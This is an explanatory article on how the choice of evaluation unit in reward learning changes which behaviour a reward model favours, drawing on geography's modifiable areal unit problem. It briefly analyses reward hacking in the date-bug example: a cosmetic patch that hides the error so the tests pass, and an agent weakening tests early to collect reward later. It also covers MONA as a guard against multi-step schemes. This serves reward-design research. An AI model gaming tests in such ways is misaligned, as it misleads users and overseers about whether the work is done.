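# How the choice of evaluation unit changes what learned reward models reward

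## Reward models and the units in which behaviour is judged

A reward model is a function, learned from judgements of behaviour, that scores new behaviour. AI developers use reward models when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer or a sound software fix. People, or programs standing in for them, judge a sample of behaviour. Developers fit the reward model to those judgements, then train an AI system to earn high scores from it.

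An evaluation unit is the stretch of behaviour that a judge treats as one item. It could be a single frame of a video, a two-second clip, one line of a calculation, a whole reply, or a task that took all afternoon. Short units are quick to judge, and long ones carry more context. There is reason to suspect that the choice of unit can also change what a reward model learns to reward. Geographers have known since the 1930s that redrawing the zones of a map can similarly change, or even reverse, a statistical result computed from zone totals. The comparison with learned rewards is pieced together from results that researchers obtained for other purposes, so it should be trusted only as far as those results support it.

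### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent observes the current state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). For an agent that repairs software, a whole command, such as opening a file, is often a more natural unit of action.

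A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each possible action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The return is the total reward along a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. To discount a reward that arrives *t* steps from now, we multiply it by a discount factor between 0 and 1 raised to the power *t*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is four steps away counts for about 0.66. With a factor of 1, all rewards count in full, and with a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts.

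Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Where there is no score, a reward model supplies one, and its optimum is the behaviour with the highest total reward. Two reward models can rate most behaviour similarly and still have very different optima, which matters because training pushes the policy towards the optimum.

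### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) sets out a procedure that much later work resembles. The policy acts and produces trajectories, and the software shows a person pairs of clips from them, each one to two seconds long. The person says which clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign a reward to each step so that the sums over clips predict the person's choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, which produces new trajectories to compare.

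The link between rewards and choices is a formula usually named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over the steps of clip A. Then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The probability is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. It is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference grows. Elo ratings in chess turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way.

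Suppose two clips, A and B, have three steps each. The model currently gives the steps of A rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1.5, and the steps of B rewards of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which sum to 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is about 0.73. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, which is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. If the judge picks B, training raises the rewards of steps like those in B and lowers the rewards of steps like those in A.

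The judge compares whole clips and doesn't say which steps mattered. The formula uses only each clip's total reward, so the fitting procedure has to infer from many overlapping comparisons how much each step contributed. Dividing a result among the actions that led to it in this way is called credit assignment.

The formula also does not fix the overall level of the scores. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every item's score changes none of the probabilities. This is harmless when whole items are scored, but less so when the scores of individual steps are later added up, as the example below will show.

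For chat assistants, the item judged is usually a complete reply. In the standard design that Xiao and Zhu describe, a network processes the prompt and reply, then converts its internal representation at the last token into one number. Training uses pairs of replies and the same logistic formula. The trained model then scores each reply on its own, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model.

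### One bug, four choices

Choosing a reward model's unit, or granularity, involves at least four decisions: what the judge sees, what the model scores, how scores for small units are combined into a score for a larger one, and over what span training optimises the policy. People often speak of these as a single decision. A constructed example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a program crashes whenever a user enters 29 February. An agent deals with the bug in five steps: it finds the file that handles dates, reads the relevant function, edits it, runs the tests, and writes a summary. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorts a software agent's actions into much the same kinds. This run could go two ways. In the honest run, the agent searches clumsily, corrects the leap-year rule, and writes a poor summary. In the cosmetic run, the agent searches quickly, adds code that hides the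 error, and writes an excellent summary. The program no longer crashes, but it stores the wrong date, and the tests pass because they do not check the stored date.

#### What the judge sees

A judge shown only the cosmetic edit sees two tidy lines of code and may well approve them. If the judge also sees the bug report and the surrounding function, they have a fair chance of noticing that the date is still wrong. A judge shown the entire run has all the evidence but also the most to read, and reads the polished summary last.

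*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists four sizes of target for feedback, treated as points on a spectrum: a single state or action, a segment, a whole episode, and the agent's behaviour in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions an intermediate proposal, in which the judge labels each step separately but sees several steps of one episode together for context, so each label covers only part of what the judge saw.

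#### What the model scores

The scored unit is the stretch to which the model assigns one number, and it can differ from the judged unit. In the 2017 procedure, people judge clips but the model scores steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides reward models for language models into outcome reward models, which evaluate a whole response, and process reward models, which evaluate each reasoning step separately. But outcome reward models can also score units smaller than a response. In the design Lambert treats as standard for them, training labels every token with the verdict on the final answer, and the trained model gives a probability of correctness at each token, so the scored unit is the token even though the judged unit is the answer.

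Reward models for software agents vary in the same way. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) feeds the full run to a reward model, which returns one score between 0 and 1 and is trained on labels from running tests. Han and colleagues call theirs a "process reward model", but it also gives one score to the completed run and is trained on comparisons of whole runs. Reinforcement learning then applies the run's combined result to every step, so in the honest run the clumsy search would get the same credit as the correct edit. Once the agent is trained and in use, they use the same model to score partial runs with one candidate action added. Because the model was trained only on completed runs, it is an open question whether its scores for partial runs mean the same thing.

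*SWE-MILE* (2026), by contrast, rewards each step according to the change in how much of the relevant files the agent has viewed and in the share of failing tests that now pass. This reward is computed rather than learned from judgements, but it shows how different a step-level signal can look. Finding and reading the date file would earn some reward, while the summary would earn none because it changes neither measure.

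Judging by step also requires deciding where each step starts and ends. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the definition of a step "itself a non-trivial decision". Suppose an agent makes an edit and then runs the tests. A judge can give the agent credit for running the tests, however bad the edit was, if the test run counts as a separate step, but the two get a single score if they count as one step.

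#### How small scores become a large one

Suppose a competent judge has scored every step and the reward model has learned those scores perfectly. The honest run gets 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The cosmetic run gets 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, with the third score low because this judge spotted the bad edit. Comparing the runs still requires an aggregation rule, which turns the scores of small units into a score for a larger one.

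| Aggregation rule | Honest run | Cosmetic run | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 3.8 | Cosmetic |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.76 | Cosmetic |
| Last value | 0.5 | 0.9 | Cosmetic |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.131 | Honest |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 | Honest |

Three of the five rules favour the run that leaves the bug in place, even though every step was judged correctly. The sum and the mean allow four good steps to outweigh one fatal one. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which concerns agents for data analysis, describes these two as the typical choices. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long series of changes, uses a stricter rule, under which an agent solves a task only if it passes every step. When steps are marked pass or fail, this rule is equivalent to taking either the minimum or the product of the marks.

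The sum and the mean can rank runs differently when the runs differ in length. If the agent in the honest run needlessly repeats the tests three more times, at 0.5 a time, the sum rises from 3.5 to 5.0 while the mean falls from 0.70 to about 0.63. Whether a reward model that sums its scores encourages this padding depends on a constant added to every step score, which the logistic formula leaves open. If 0.7 is subtracted from every step score, the original run totals 0 and the padded run totals −0.6. Comparisons between runs of equal length fit both versions of the model equally well, so the judges' answers cannot determine whether padding should raise the total. Christiano and colleagues set the constant by convention, shifting the rewards to an average of zero. The convention is sensible, but an agent that can decide when to stop will be sensitive to it.

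#### Over what span training optimises the policy

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual preference training of chat assistants as a single-step problem. The episode ends after the model reads a prompt and gives one reply, so there are no later rewards to discount. Training for agents instead maximises a discounted sum of rewards over many steps.

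If training optimises each step of the bug fix only for its own score, the agent learns to make searches that look good. If training optimises the whole task, the search is also credited with part of any later reward; with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the fifth step is worth 0.66 at the first. The agent can then learn to give up immediate reward for a later benefit, for example by using a step to add a test that exposes the bug. It can also learn to weaken the tests early and collect the reward for passing them later.

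In *MONA* (2025), training optimises only the immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Optimising over a shorter span than the overseer considers is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step schemes that the overseer does not understand.

The unit can also cover more than one attempt. Suppose the agent's first patch fails its tests, and a second attempt, starting from the original code, passes. *FC-SWE* (2026) treats each attempt as its own unit and gives them rewards of 0 and 1. Treating the chain of attempts as the unit would give both a reward of 1 from the same test results, which the paper rejects because the failed patch would be rewarded for a later success. That seems right if the aim is a good first patch, but a user who only wants the bug fixed might reasonably care about the chain.

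### Scale-consistency

Reward learning is scale-consistent if it ranks policies the same way, apart from noise, whichever evaluation unit its designers use. To check this for the date bug, one could train one reward model on judgements of steps and another on judgements of whole runs, then compare the average total reward each gives to a policy that makes honest repairs and to one that makes cosmetic repairs. The totals may differ between models, but both models must rank the two policies in the same order. The definition allows for noise because two reward models trained on different samples of the same kind of judgement will also sometimes disagree. Scale-consistency is weaker than correctness, since a method that favours the cosmetic policy at every unit is still scale-consistent.

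Requiring reward models to agree only on the single best run would be too weak. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally useful for picking the best of many runs, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%, but one was clearly worse at separating successful runs from failed ones in general. Training improved steadily when the better model supplied the reward, but became unstable and eventually collapsed with the other.

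Christiano and colleagues call preferences "generated by" a reward function if the judge always prefers the segment whose step rewards have the larger sum. If judges did this at every length, with the same step rewards each time, their judgements of clips and of whole runs would be evidence about the same underlying quantity. But a person who checks whether a finished repair has removed the bug is probably not adding up rewards for five steps.

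Two questions remain. Can reward learning from real judges be scale-consistent, or will it always depend somewhat on the unit? And can a developer who has built a reward model using one unit test whether using another would have changed the ranking of the policies?

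## Iowa's counties: how redrawing zones changes a correlation

Geographers ran into both questions long before anyone trained a reward model. Their data came in zones rather than clips or runs. A census office publishes the average income of a district, not the income of each household in it, and whoever drew the district's boundaries could have put them elsewhere. Geographers had the most trouble with the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

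In a constructed map of four counties, merging two neighbors can change the correlation between two quantities, x and y, from 0 to either −1 or +1, even though the county values stay the same. The counties form a two-by-two square, and each has a value of 0 or 1 for x and for y. The top counties have (x, y) values of (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the bottom counties have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every combination occurs once, so the correlation is 0. Merging the two top counties and averaging their values gives three zones with (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lie on a falling line, so the correlation is −1. Merging the two bottom counties instead gives zones with (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which have a correlation of +1.

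Statistics from grouped data depend on how the groups are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. They divide it into a scale effect and a zoning effect. A scale effect is a change in the result from using larger or smaller units, as when four counties become three zones. A zoning effect is a change from moving boundaries while keeping the number of units the same, as when we merge the bottom pair rather than the top pair.

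### Census tracts, states and counties

In 1934 Gehlke and Biehl noticed that correlations changed as they merged neighbouring census tracts, the small areas for which the US census reports results. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a later simulation study, gives their figures. One correlation strengthened steadily from −0.502 to −0.763 as the areas grew. Another started at −0.563, weakened for a while, and ended at −0.621.

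The correlation changed more in Robinson's 1950 study of race and illiteracy. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, reports that it was 0.946 across nine large divisions of the United States and 0.203 across individuals. Across states it was 0.773. Someone who had only the figures for the nine divisions might have concluded, quite wrongly, that race almost determined whether a person could read. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of treating a relation between groups as a relation between individuals.

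These studies compared larger units with smaller ones. Openshaw and Taylor, who named the modifiable areal unit problem in 1979, also wanted to know how much a correlation could change if the number of zones stayed fixed and only the boundaries moved. Across Iowa's 99 counties, they found a correlation of 0.3466 between the Republican share of the vote in 1968 and the share of older residents in the 1970 census.

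Openshaw and Taylor first tried some existing ways of dividing the state, such as the congressional districts that each party had proposed. Then they had a computer draw random maps. To make six zones, the program picks six counties at random as seeds. It then repeatedly picks a zone at random and adds a random unassigned county that borders it, until every county belongs to a zone. The zones are contiguous, but the program doesn't use any data on votes or age. They ran this procedure 10,000 times and found that the correlation varied widely even when the number of zones stayed the same.

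A reproduction of the experiment in open-source software appeared in April 2026. It uses the 1968 presidential vote and the share of residents over 60, which have a county-level correlation of 0.22. Openshaw and Taylor had averaged the county percentages, which gave small counties as much weight as large ones. The reproduction corrects this shortcut by adding up people and votes before calculating percentages. For each number of zones, it draws 1,000 random contiguous maps.

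| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Mean correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.363 | 0.590 | 0.990 |
| 12 | −0.184 | 0.451 | 0.842 |
| 24 | −0.015 | 0.349 | 0.732 |
| 48 | 0.044 | 0.285 | 0.501 |
| 78 | 0.106 | 0.240 | 0.363 |
| 98 | 0.183 | 0.221 | 0.253 |

The mean column shows the scale effect, with the typical correlation rising from 0.22 to 0.59 as the zones get larger. Each row shows the zoning effect. With six zones, older areas vote slightly less Republican on one map, while age predicts the vote almost perfectly on another. Even with 98 zones, where each map merges just one pair of counties, the correlation ranges from 0.183 to 0.253 depending on the pair. If the zones need not be contiguous, six groups can give correlations from −0.594 to 0.985. Congressional districts gave 0.819, but this figure is rough because the code counts a county in every district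 it touches.

*Problems of Scale and Zoning*, from UCGIS, a consortium of universities that work on geographic information science, describes stronger associations at coarser scales as a general tendency. The same map of Iowa also produces exceptions, so analysts cannot correct for zone size by assuming that larger zones always strengthen a correlation. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* used a program to generate artificial data for Iowa's counties with the original correlation of 0.3466. For one pair of variables, chosen because its results were among the most extreme, the average correlation fell to 0.22 with ten zones, and correlations on single maps ranged from −0.76 to 0.90.

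### Variation within and between zones

Averaging over a zone discards the differences inside it. Write a for the share of the variance of x that lies within zones, and b for the same share of y. Then the correlation ρ at the finest scale splits into two parts:

ρ = √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × ρ_between + √(ab) × ρ_within

Here ρ_between is the correlation of the zone averages, and ρ_within is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. An analyst who has only zone averages can calculate ρ_between and nothing else in the formula.

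In the four-county map, merging the top row puts half of each variable's variance inside the merged zone. The correlation is +1 within that zone and −1 between zones, so the formula gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which is the correlation before merging. Merging the bottom row also loses half of the variance, but the correlation is then −1 within the zone and +1 between zones. So we cannot predict how the correlation will change from the amount of variation lost. Openshaw and Taylor found no clear relation between the two in Iowa, and neither did the 2026 reproduction.

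Huang gives an example closer to Robinson's. Suppose only 10% of the variance of each variable lies between zones, the correlation between zones is 0.9, and the correlation within them is 0.1. The fine-scale correlation is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Both 0.9 and 0.18 are correct, the first for the relationship between zones and the second for the relationship at the fine scale.

### What limits the effect

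How far redrawing zones can change a correlation depends on whether the mapmaker has seen the data. Huang proves that a mapmaker who has seen the data can use three or more zones to produce any correlation from −1 to 1, whatever the correlation at the finest scale. This holds even if someone else sets each zone's share of the population. The proof assumes that the mapmaker can divide the territory as finely as they like and that the two variables don't have an exact linear relationship.

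Even if each zone must be a single connected piece, the mapmaker can come as close as they like to any correlation by drawing long thin strips that wind side by side through the territory. The theorem does not apply exactly to Iowa's counties because they are indivisible, but grouping a limited number of units in different ways can still produce very different correlations. In one of Huang's simulations, the fine-scale correlation was 0.35, and grouping 400 indivisible units into 20 connected zones gave correlations from −0.95 to 1.00.

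With two zones the correlation can only be 1 or −1, because any two points lie on a line. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, correlate population density with the Democratic vote in 2020 and report a nearly perfect negative correlation across Idaho's two congressional districts.

The effect is small when places in the same zone resemble one another. If the share of variance within zones is a for both variables, Huang proves that the zonal correlation differs from the fine-scale correlation ρ by at most

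a(1 + |ρ|) / (1 − a)

If the fine-scale correlation is 0.3 and 10% of the variance lies within zones, the zone-level correlation can differ from it by at most 0.144. If half of the variance lies within zones, the bound is 1.3, which rules nothing out because no correlation can be further than that from 0.3. Compact zones tend to keep the difference small because nearby places tend to be alike. If both variables change smoothly across the territory, halving the diameter of the zones cuts the main term of the bound to a quarter. For more jagged data, that term may only halve.

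A third result applies to zones fixed without reference to the data, such as a regular grid. Huang treats the two variables, x and y, as random patterns with the same statistical character everywhere. He uses the variances and covariances expected over all such patterns to calculate the correlation that a given kind of zone produces. Each pattern is a mixture of long regional waves and shorter local ones, and x and y may be correlated differently at each wavelength. Large zones average away the short waves and keep the long ones. The resulting correlation therefore stays within the range spanned by zero and the correlations at individual wavelengths. For example, a fixed grid will not produce a correlation above 0.5 unless x and y have one above 0.5 at some wavelength.

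For the correlation to be the same at every scale and for every zone shape, a much stricter condition must hold. Let C_x(h) be the covariance between x at one place and x at another place a displacement h away, define C_y(h) in the same way, and let C_xy(h) be the covariance between x at one place and y at the other. A non-zero correlation ρ is stable if and only if, for some positive number λ and every h,

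C_y(h) = λ C_x(h) and ½[C_xy(h) + C_xy(−h)] = ρ√λ C_x(h)

This condition means that similarity fades with distance in the same way for x, for y, and for the relation between them. There is no obvious reason why votes and ages should satisfy it. Huang proves that when the condition fails and the fine-scale correlation is not zero, some arrangement of at most two connected zone shapes gives a different correlation.

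Huang's limits apply to what a design gives in expectation, and the result for one state with six zones can be far from that. The limits are therefore consistent with the range in Iowa, where random maps that ignored the data gave correlations from −0.363 to 0.990. Those are the lowest and highest values from 1,000 maps, and picking them out means choosing maps after seeing the data.

Checking several maps can reveal that a correlation is unstable, but Huang proves that it can never show the correlation is stable, even if every map gives the same result. Suppose n designs all give the fine-scale correlation. Divide the wavelengths into n + 2 bands, and adjust the correlation up or down in each band. Keeping all n results and the fine-scale correlation unchanged imposes n + 1 conditions. Because there are n + 2 bands to adjust, at least one combination of adjustments satisfies all the conditions.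 That combination changes none of the n results, but it would change the result of some other design.

Huang proves that a statistic calculated from zone averages can, in general, be unaffected by zoning only if it depends only on the overall mean. Redrawing zones therefore changes variances, correlations and slopes, and it can change the mean too unless larger zones get more weight. Wong (2004) reports in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* that the non-white share of Washington, D.C.'s population is 0.69 for the whole city, 0.72 across census tracts and 0.56 across ZIP codes, presumably because each ZIP code counts equally regardless of its population.

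### How geographers have responded

In 1989 Tobler argued that geographers should use "frame-independent" methods, whose conclusions do not change with the zoning. Huang's theorem implies that no measure of association calculated from zone averages is frame-independent. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes build a measure that does not depend on scale, but this requires detailed data and is useful only if the researcher wanted such a measure.

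A more modest response is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other zones and reporting how much the result changes. Wikipedia's article on the problem recommends it for correlations and regressions. To test this approach, Lee and colleagues scattered 10,000 artificial observations over a grid of 100 by 100 cells, grouped the cells into square blocks, and then shifted the blocks by one cell east or south. When they drew the data unevenly, about a third of the pairs of maps disagreed on whether an association was statistically significant. One association was negative for individual cells but positive for most of the groupings.

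They prefer to justify the unit by theory. Suppose a researcher thinks that violence in Mexico depends on whether the same party controls a municipality and its state. Party control belongs to the municipality, so the municipality is the right unit, and results for other units are irrelevant. A theory that links inequality to homicide without explaining how gives no reason to choose one unit over another. They also don't think smaller units are automatically better, since splitting a municipality into neighbourhoods makes one political situation look like many separate cases. Checking other maps is then a second-best response, and it is most informative when theory has already narrowed the plausible maps to a few.

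The variation can also be informative. If a correlation is weak for small zones and strong for large ones, the two variables probably share a regional pattern but not a local one, which may be more interesting than either correlation alone. Huang quantifies this for nested zones, such as counties within states within divisions, by splitting the total covariance into contributions from each level.

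All four responses have counterparts for reward models. A developer could look for a learning method that does not depend on the unit, train with several units and compare the results, argue that one unit is right for the task, or treat a disagreement between units as evidence about the behaviour. The third option looks attractive for the date bug, because "the program now stores the right date" describes the finished repair, not any single step.

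### A cost now and a benefit later

A reward model has to learn which features of behaviour are associated with good judgements, so the invariance of the mean is not much help. The closest statistic in geography is a regression slope, the amount by which y tends to change when x rises by one unit.

Suppose that at every place y = α + βx + e, where α is a constant, β is the true effect of x, and e stands for everything else that affects y. Students of statistics learn that the estimated slope will be right if x and e are uncorrelated. Huang proves that this is not enough once we average over zones. For the slope to equal β whatever the size and shape of the connected zones, the covariance between x and e must satisfy

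C_xe(h) + C_xe(−h) = 0 for every displacement h

So x must also be uncorrelated with e at other places, or at least the covariance of x here with e there and the covariance of x there with e here must add up to zero. This condition fails if x in one place affects y in a neighboring place. In a simulation with such a spillover, Huang's estimated slope was 1.000 for single pixels and rose to 1.342 for blocks 64 pixels wide, even though x and e were uncorrelated within each pixel.

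The theorem also holds in one dimension, where the zones are intervals on a line. If the line represents time, a spillover to the next place is an effect on the next moment. Agents produce such effects constantly, for example when a careful search improves the next edit.

Here is a constructed example. At each step t of a task, a software agent either adds a check that will catch mistakes, x(t) = 1, or does not, x(t) = 0. For now it decides at random, independently at each step. Adding a check slows the current step down but makes the next step much better, and the judge's label for each step is

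y(t) = −x(t) + 2x(t−1)

Each check lowers the reward by 1 in the current step and raises it by 2 in the next. Over a five-step task, an agent that never adds a check gets a total reward of 0, and one that adds a check at every step gets 3, because the last check lowers the reward by 1 with no later step to raise it.

Now suppose that a developer divides long runs of behaviour into units of L steps, adds up the labels and the checks in each unit, and regresses one sum on the other. The slope becomes the reward model's weight for adding a check. Let v be the variance of x at one step. The summed x has variance Lv. Each of the L checks contributes −v to the covariance through its cost. The benefit of every check except the one at the last step falls inside the same unit, which contributes 2v for each of L − 1 checks. The weight is therefore

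(−L + 2(L − 1)) / L = 1 − 2/L

For single steps, the weight is −1 and the optimum is never to add a check. For two-step units, the weight is 0, so adding a check does not change the reward. The weight is 1/3 for three-step units and 0.8 for ten-step units, and in both cases the optimum is always to add a check. The labels are the same throughout and correct, yet the step-level and ten-step models rank "never add a check" and "always add a check" in opposite orders, so this way of learning a reward is not scale-consistent.

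Regression and comparisons give the fitted weight the same sign. If x is a normally distributed quantity, such as the effort spent on checks, and a judge compares units by their summed labels using the logistic formula, the weight changes sign at the same length as it does with regression.

Moving the boundaries between units can have the same effect, even when the units stay the same length. Suppose the agent can add checks only on odd-numbered steps, perhaps because it runs tests on the even ones, and each check causes a loss on its own step and a benefit on the next. If two-step units start on odd steps, each unit contains both the loss and the benefit of the same check, and the weight is +1. If they start on even steps, each unit contains the benefit of the previous check and the loss from a new one. Because the agent decides about each check independently, the earlier benefit is noise,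 and the weight is −1. Moving the boundaries by one step therefore changes "always check" to "never check".

The problem lies partly in the model, not just in the unit. If the developer gives the model two features, the checks at the current step and the checks at the step before, it recovers the true weights of −1 and 2 at any unit length, and checks always come out as worthwhile. A reward model that can use the recent history of a run could therefore avoid the flip in principle. But long units make the two weights harder to tell apart. In units of 100 steps, the two sums differ only at the ends and have a correlation of 0.99, so noisy labels would leave a lot of uncertainty about how much each feature contributes. The developer must also know how far back to look, because a model that uses only the previous step would miss an effect that arrives ten steps later.

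Another remedy is to choose a unit long enough to contain most of the delayed effects. Here, L = 10 is already long enough to give the right sign, but longer units yield fewer labels from the same amount of behaviour.

### Where the comparison with maps fails

Geographers mostly work with averages, while reinforcement learning usually adds rewards up. Huang's theorems are about zone means, and totals behave differently because they also depend on the size of the zone. This makes no difference in the example above, where all the units have the same length. But suppose some runs last five steps and others ten, the agent does x on about half of its steps, and every step gets a label of 1 whether the agent does x or not. The short runs average 2.5 occurrences of x and a total label of 5, and the long runs average 5 occurrences and a total of 10. A regression on totals therefore gives x a positive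 weight even though x has no effect on the label, while a regression on averages per step gives it a weight of zero. Dividing by length removes this error, but it also discards any real value that comes from doing more.

The more serious difference is that Iowa's counties and residents stayed where they were when Openshaw and Taylor drew their random maps, whereas a policy changes its behaviour in response to the learned reward it is trained on. That can change the units too, for instance if the policy splits or merges steps so that a drawback falls on the other side of a boundary. Even if a developer fixes the rule for dividing up behaviour in advance, which is the safer of Huang's two cases, training can still push the policy towards divisions that score well. The situation then looks more like the case in which the mapmaker has seen the data, which Huang's limits for fixed zones do not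 cover.

A county's Republican vote count is the sum of its residents' Republican votes, so every map of Iowa regroups the same votes. The constructed example has the same property because it adds up step labels. If a verdict on a whole run is not such a sum, as seemed likely for the date bug, the labels themselves change with the unit, and the mathematics of zoning explains only part of the disagreement.

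## Short clips and whole episodes in games and simulated robotics

In a video game or robot simulator, the software computes the true reward at every step. Researchers can hide that reward from the agent, use it in place of a person to answer comparisons, and later use it to score the trained agent. The simulated judge picks whichever clip has the larger sum of true rewards, so it judges short and long clips by the same step rewards. If clip length still matters with this judge, the cause must be the learning procedure or the amount of data. If clip length matters only with human judges, they are probably not just adding up rewards.

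### How much to show the judge

Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of short clips, judged either by people or by a program that used the true reward. In eight simulated robotics tasks, the clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. In seven Atari games, they lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results in the games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. With 900 comparisons in under an hour, the team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

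Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. The 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work, in less than ten times the human time.

The team also cut the clips to a single frame on the robotics tasks, keeping the number of simulated comparisons at 700. The agents did much worse, and the team concluded that matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Missing context could not have affected the simulated judgments, so the most likely reason is that each comparison covered so little behaviour.

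"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that longer clips generally helped more per clip but less per frame. People needed a while to understand what was happening in even a short clip, but beyond a certain length, their evaluation time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that proportional range. This was a sensible way to use contractors' time, but it doesn't show whether two clip lengths would teach the same reward.

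Results from the game Qbert suggest that clip length can matter more when people judge the clips than when software does. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. An agent trained on simulated comparisons eventually played about as well as one trained on the true score, but an agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short Qbert clips are confusing and hard to evaluate. The evidence is thin because the human result comes from a single run and the human labels had other problems, such as disagreement among contractors.

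Contractors were told to judge clips in much the same way as the summing formula, by choosing the clip in which better things happen, counting only what they saw, and ignoring how many lives the agent had left. Yet in the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. This helped the agent, which outperformed one trained on the true score. People who reward progress are considering more than what happens in the clip. A judge might go further and compare clips by regret, which is how much the agent's decisions in a clip lost compared with optimal ones.

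Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse clip length for judges who look beyond the clip. Their method trains a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model, but the trade-off they describe is a general one. They assume that a judge adds up the rewards in a clip, then adds a guess about how well the agent will do from the last step onwards. The guess can be wrong by up to ν. Suppose the judge views N steps in total, in clips of L steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

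√(L ln(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) ν

where γ is the discount factor. The first term grows with L, because longer clips mean fewer of them. The second term shrinks, because the judge's guess concerns a more distant future and counts for less. For example, take γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.1. The bound is then smallest for clips of 22 steps if the judge views 1,000 steps, and for clips of 35 steps if the judge views 10,000.

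Assmus and colleagues used a simulated judge on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, to compare clips of 5 to 40 steps under viewing budgets from a sixteenth of their usual one to twice as much. The best clip length rose with the budget, so a developer who hires more contractors to judge clips has a reason to use longer ones.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with different priorities, tested clips of 50 steps, 35 steps and one step, using 300 comparisons per teacher each time. Performance held up even with single steps, though longer clips did better, perhaps because they provide more context. Teachers who judged 50-step clips also saw 50 times as much behaviour as those who judged single steps, so this is again a gain per clip rather than per frame.

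### What judgements of whole episodes leave open

More data cannot always make up for the choice of unit. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) consider unlimited comparisons by a judge who follows the logistic formula exactly. They prove that comparisons between fragments of every length determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons between only full trajectories from the starting states leave potential shaping undetermined, along with the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

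Potential shaping takes some function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a fragment of n steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a full trajectory, the first term vanishes because either discounting shrinks it to zero or the potential is zero once the task has ended. If every starting state has the same potential, the return of every full trajectory changes by the same amount, so comparing full trajectories cannot reveal the change. A fragment that stops midway keeps the potential of its last state, so comparing fragments can reveal it.

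In a constructed example without discounting, a robot walks to a door, opens it and goes through. Reward A gives these steps 0, 0 and 10. Reward B shapes A with a potential that is 0 at the start, 4 at the door, 8 once the door is open, and 0 after the end, so the same steps earn 4, 4 and 2. Both rewards add up to 10, so a judge of whole episodes gives the same answers under either. But suppose the judge compares a one-step clip of walking to the door with one of standing still, which earns 0 under both rewards. The formula then predicts even odds under A and a 98% preference for walking under B.

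Potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so if training optimises reward over the whole episode, the optimal policies are the same whether the model has learned A or B. If training optimises only the next reward, the robot has a reason to walk to the door under B but not under A. Judgements of whole episodes can therefore be enough for the first kind of training but not for the second.

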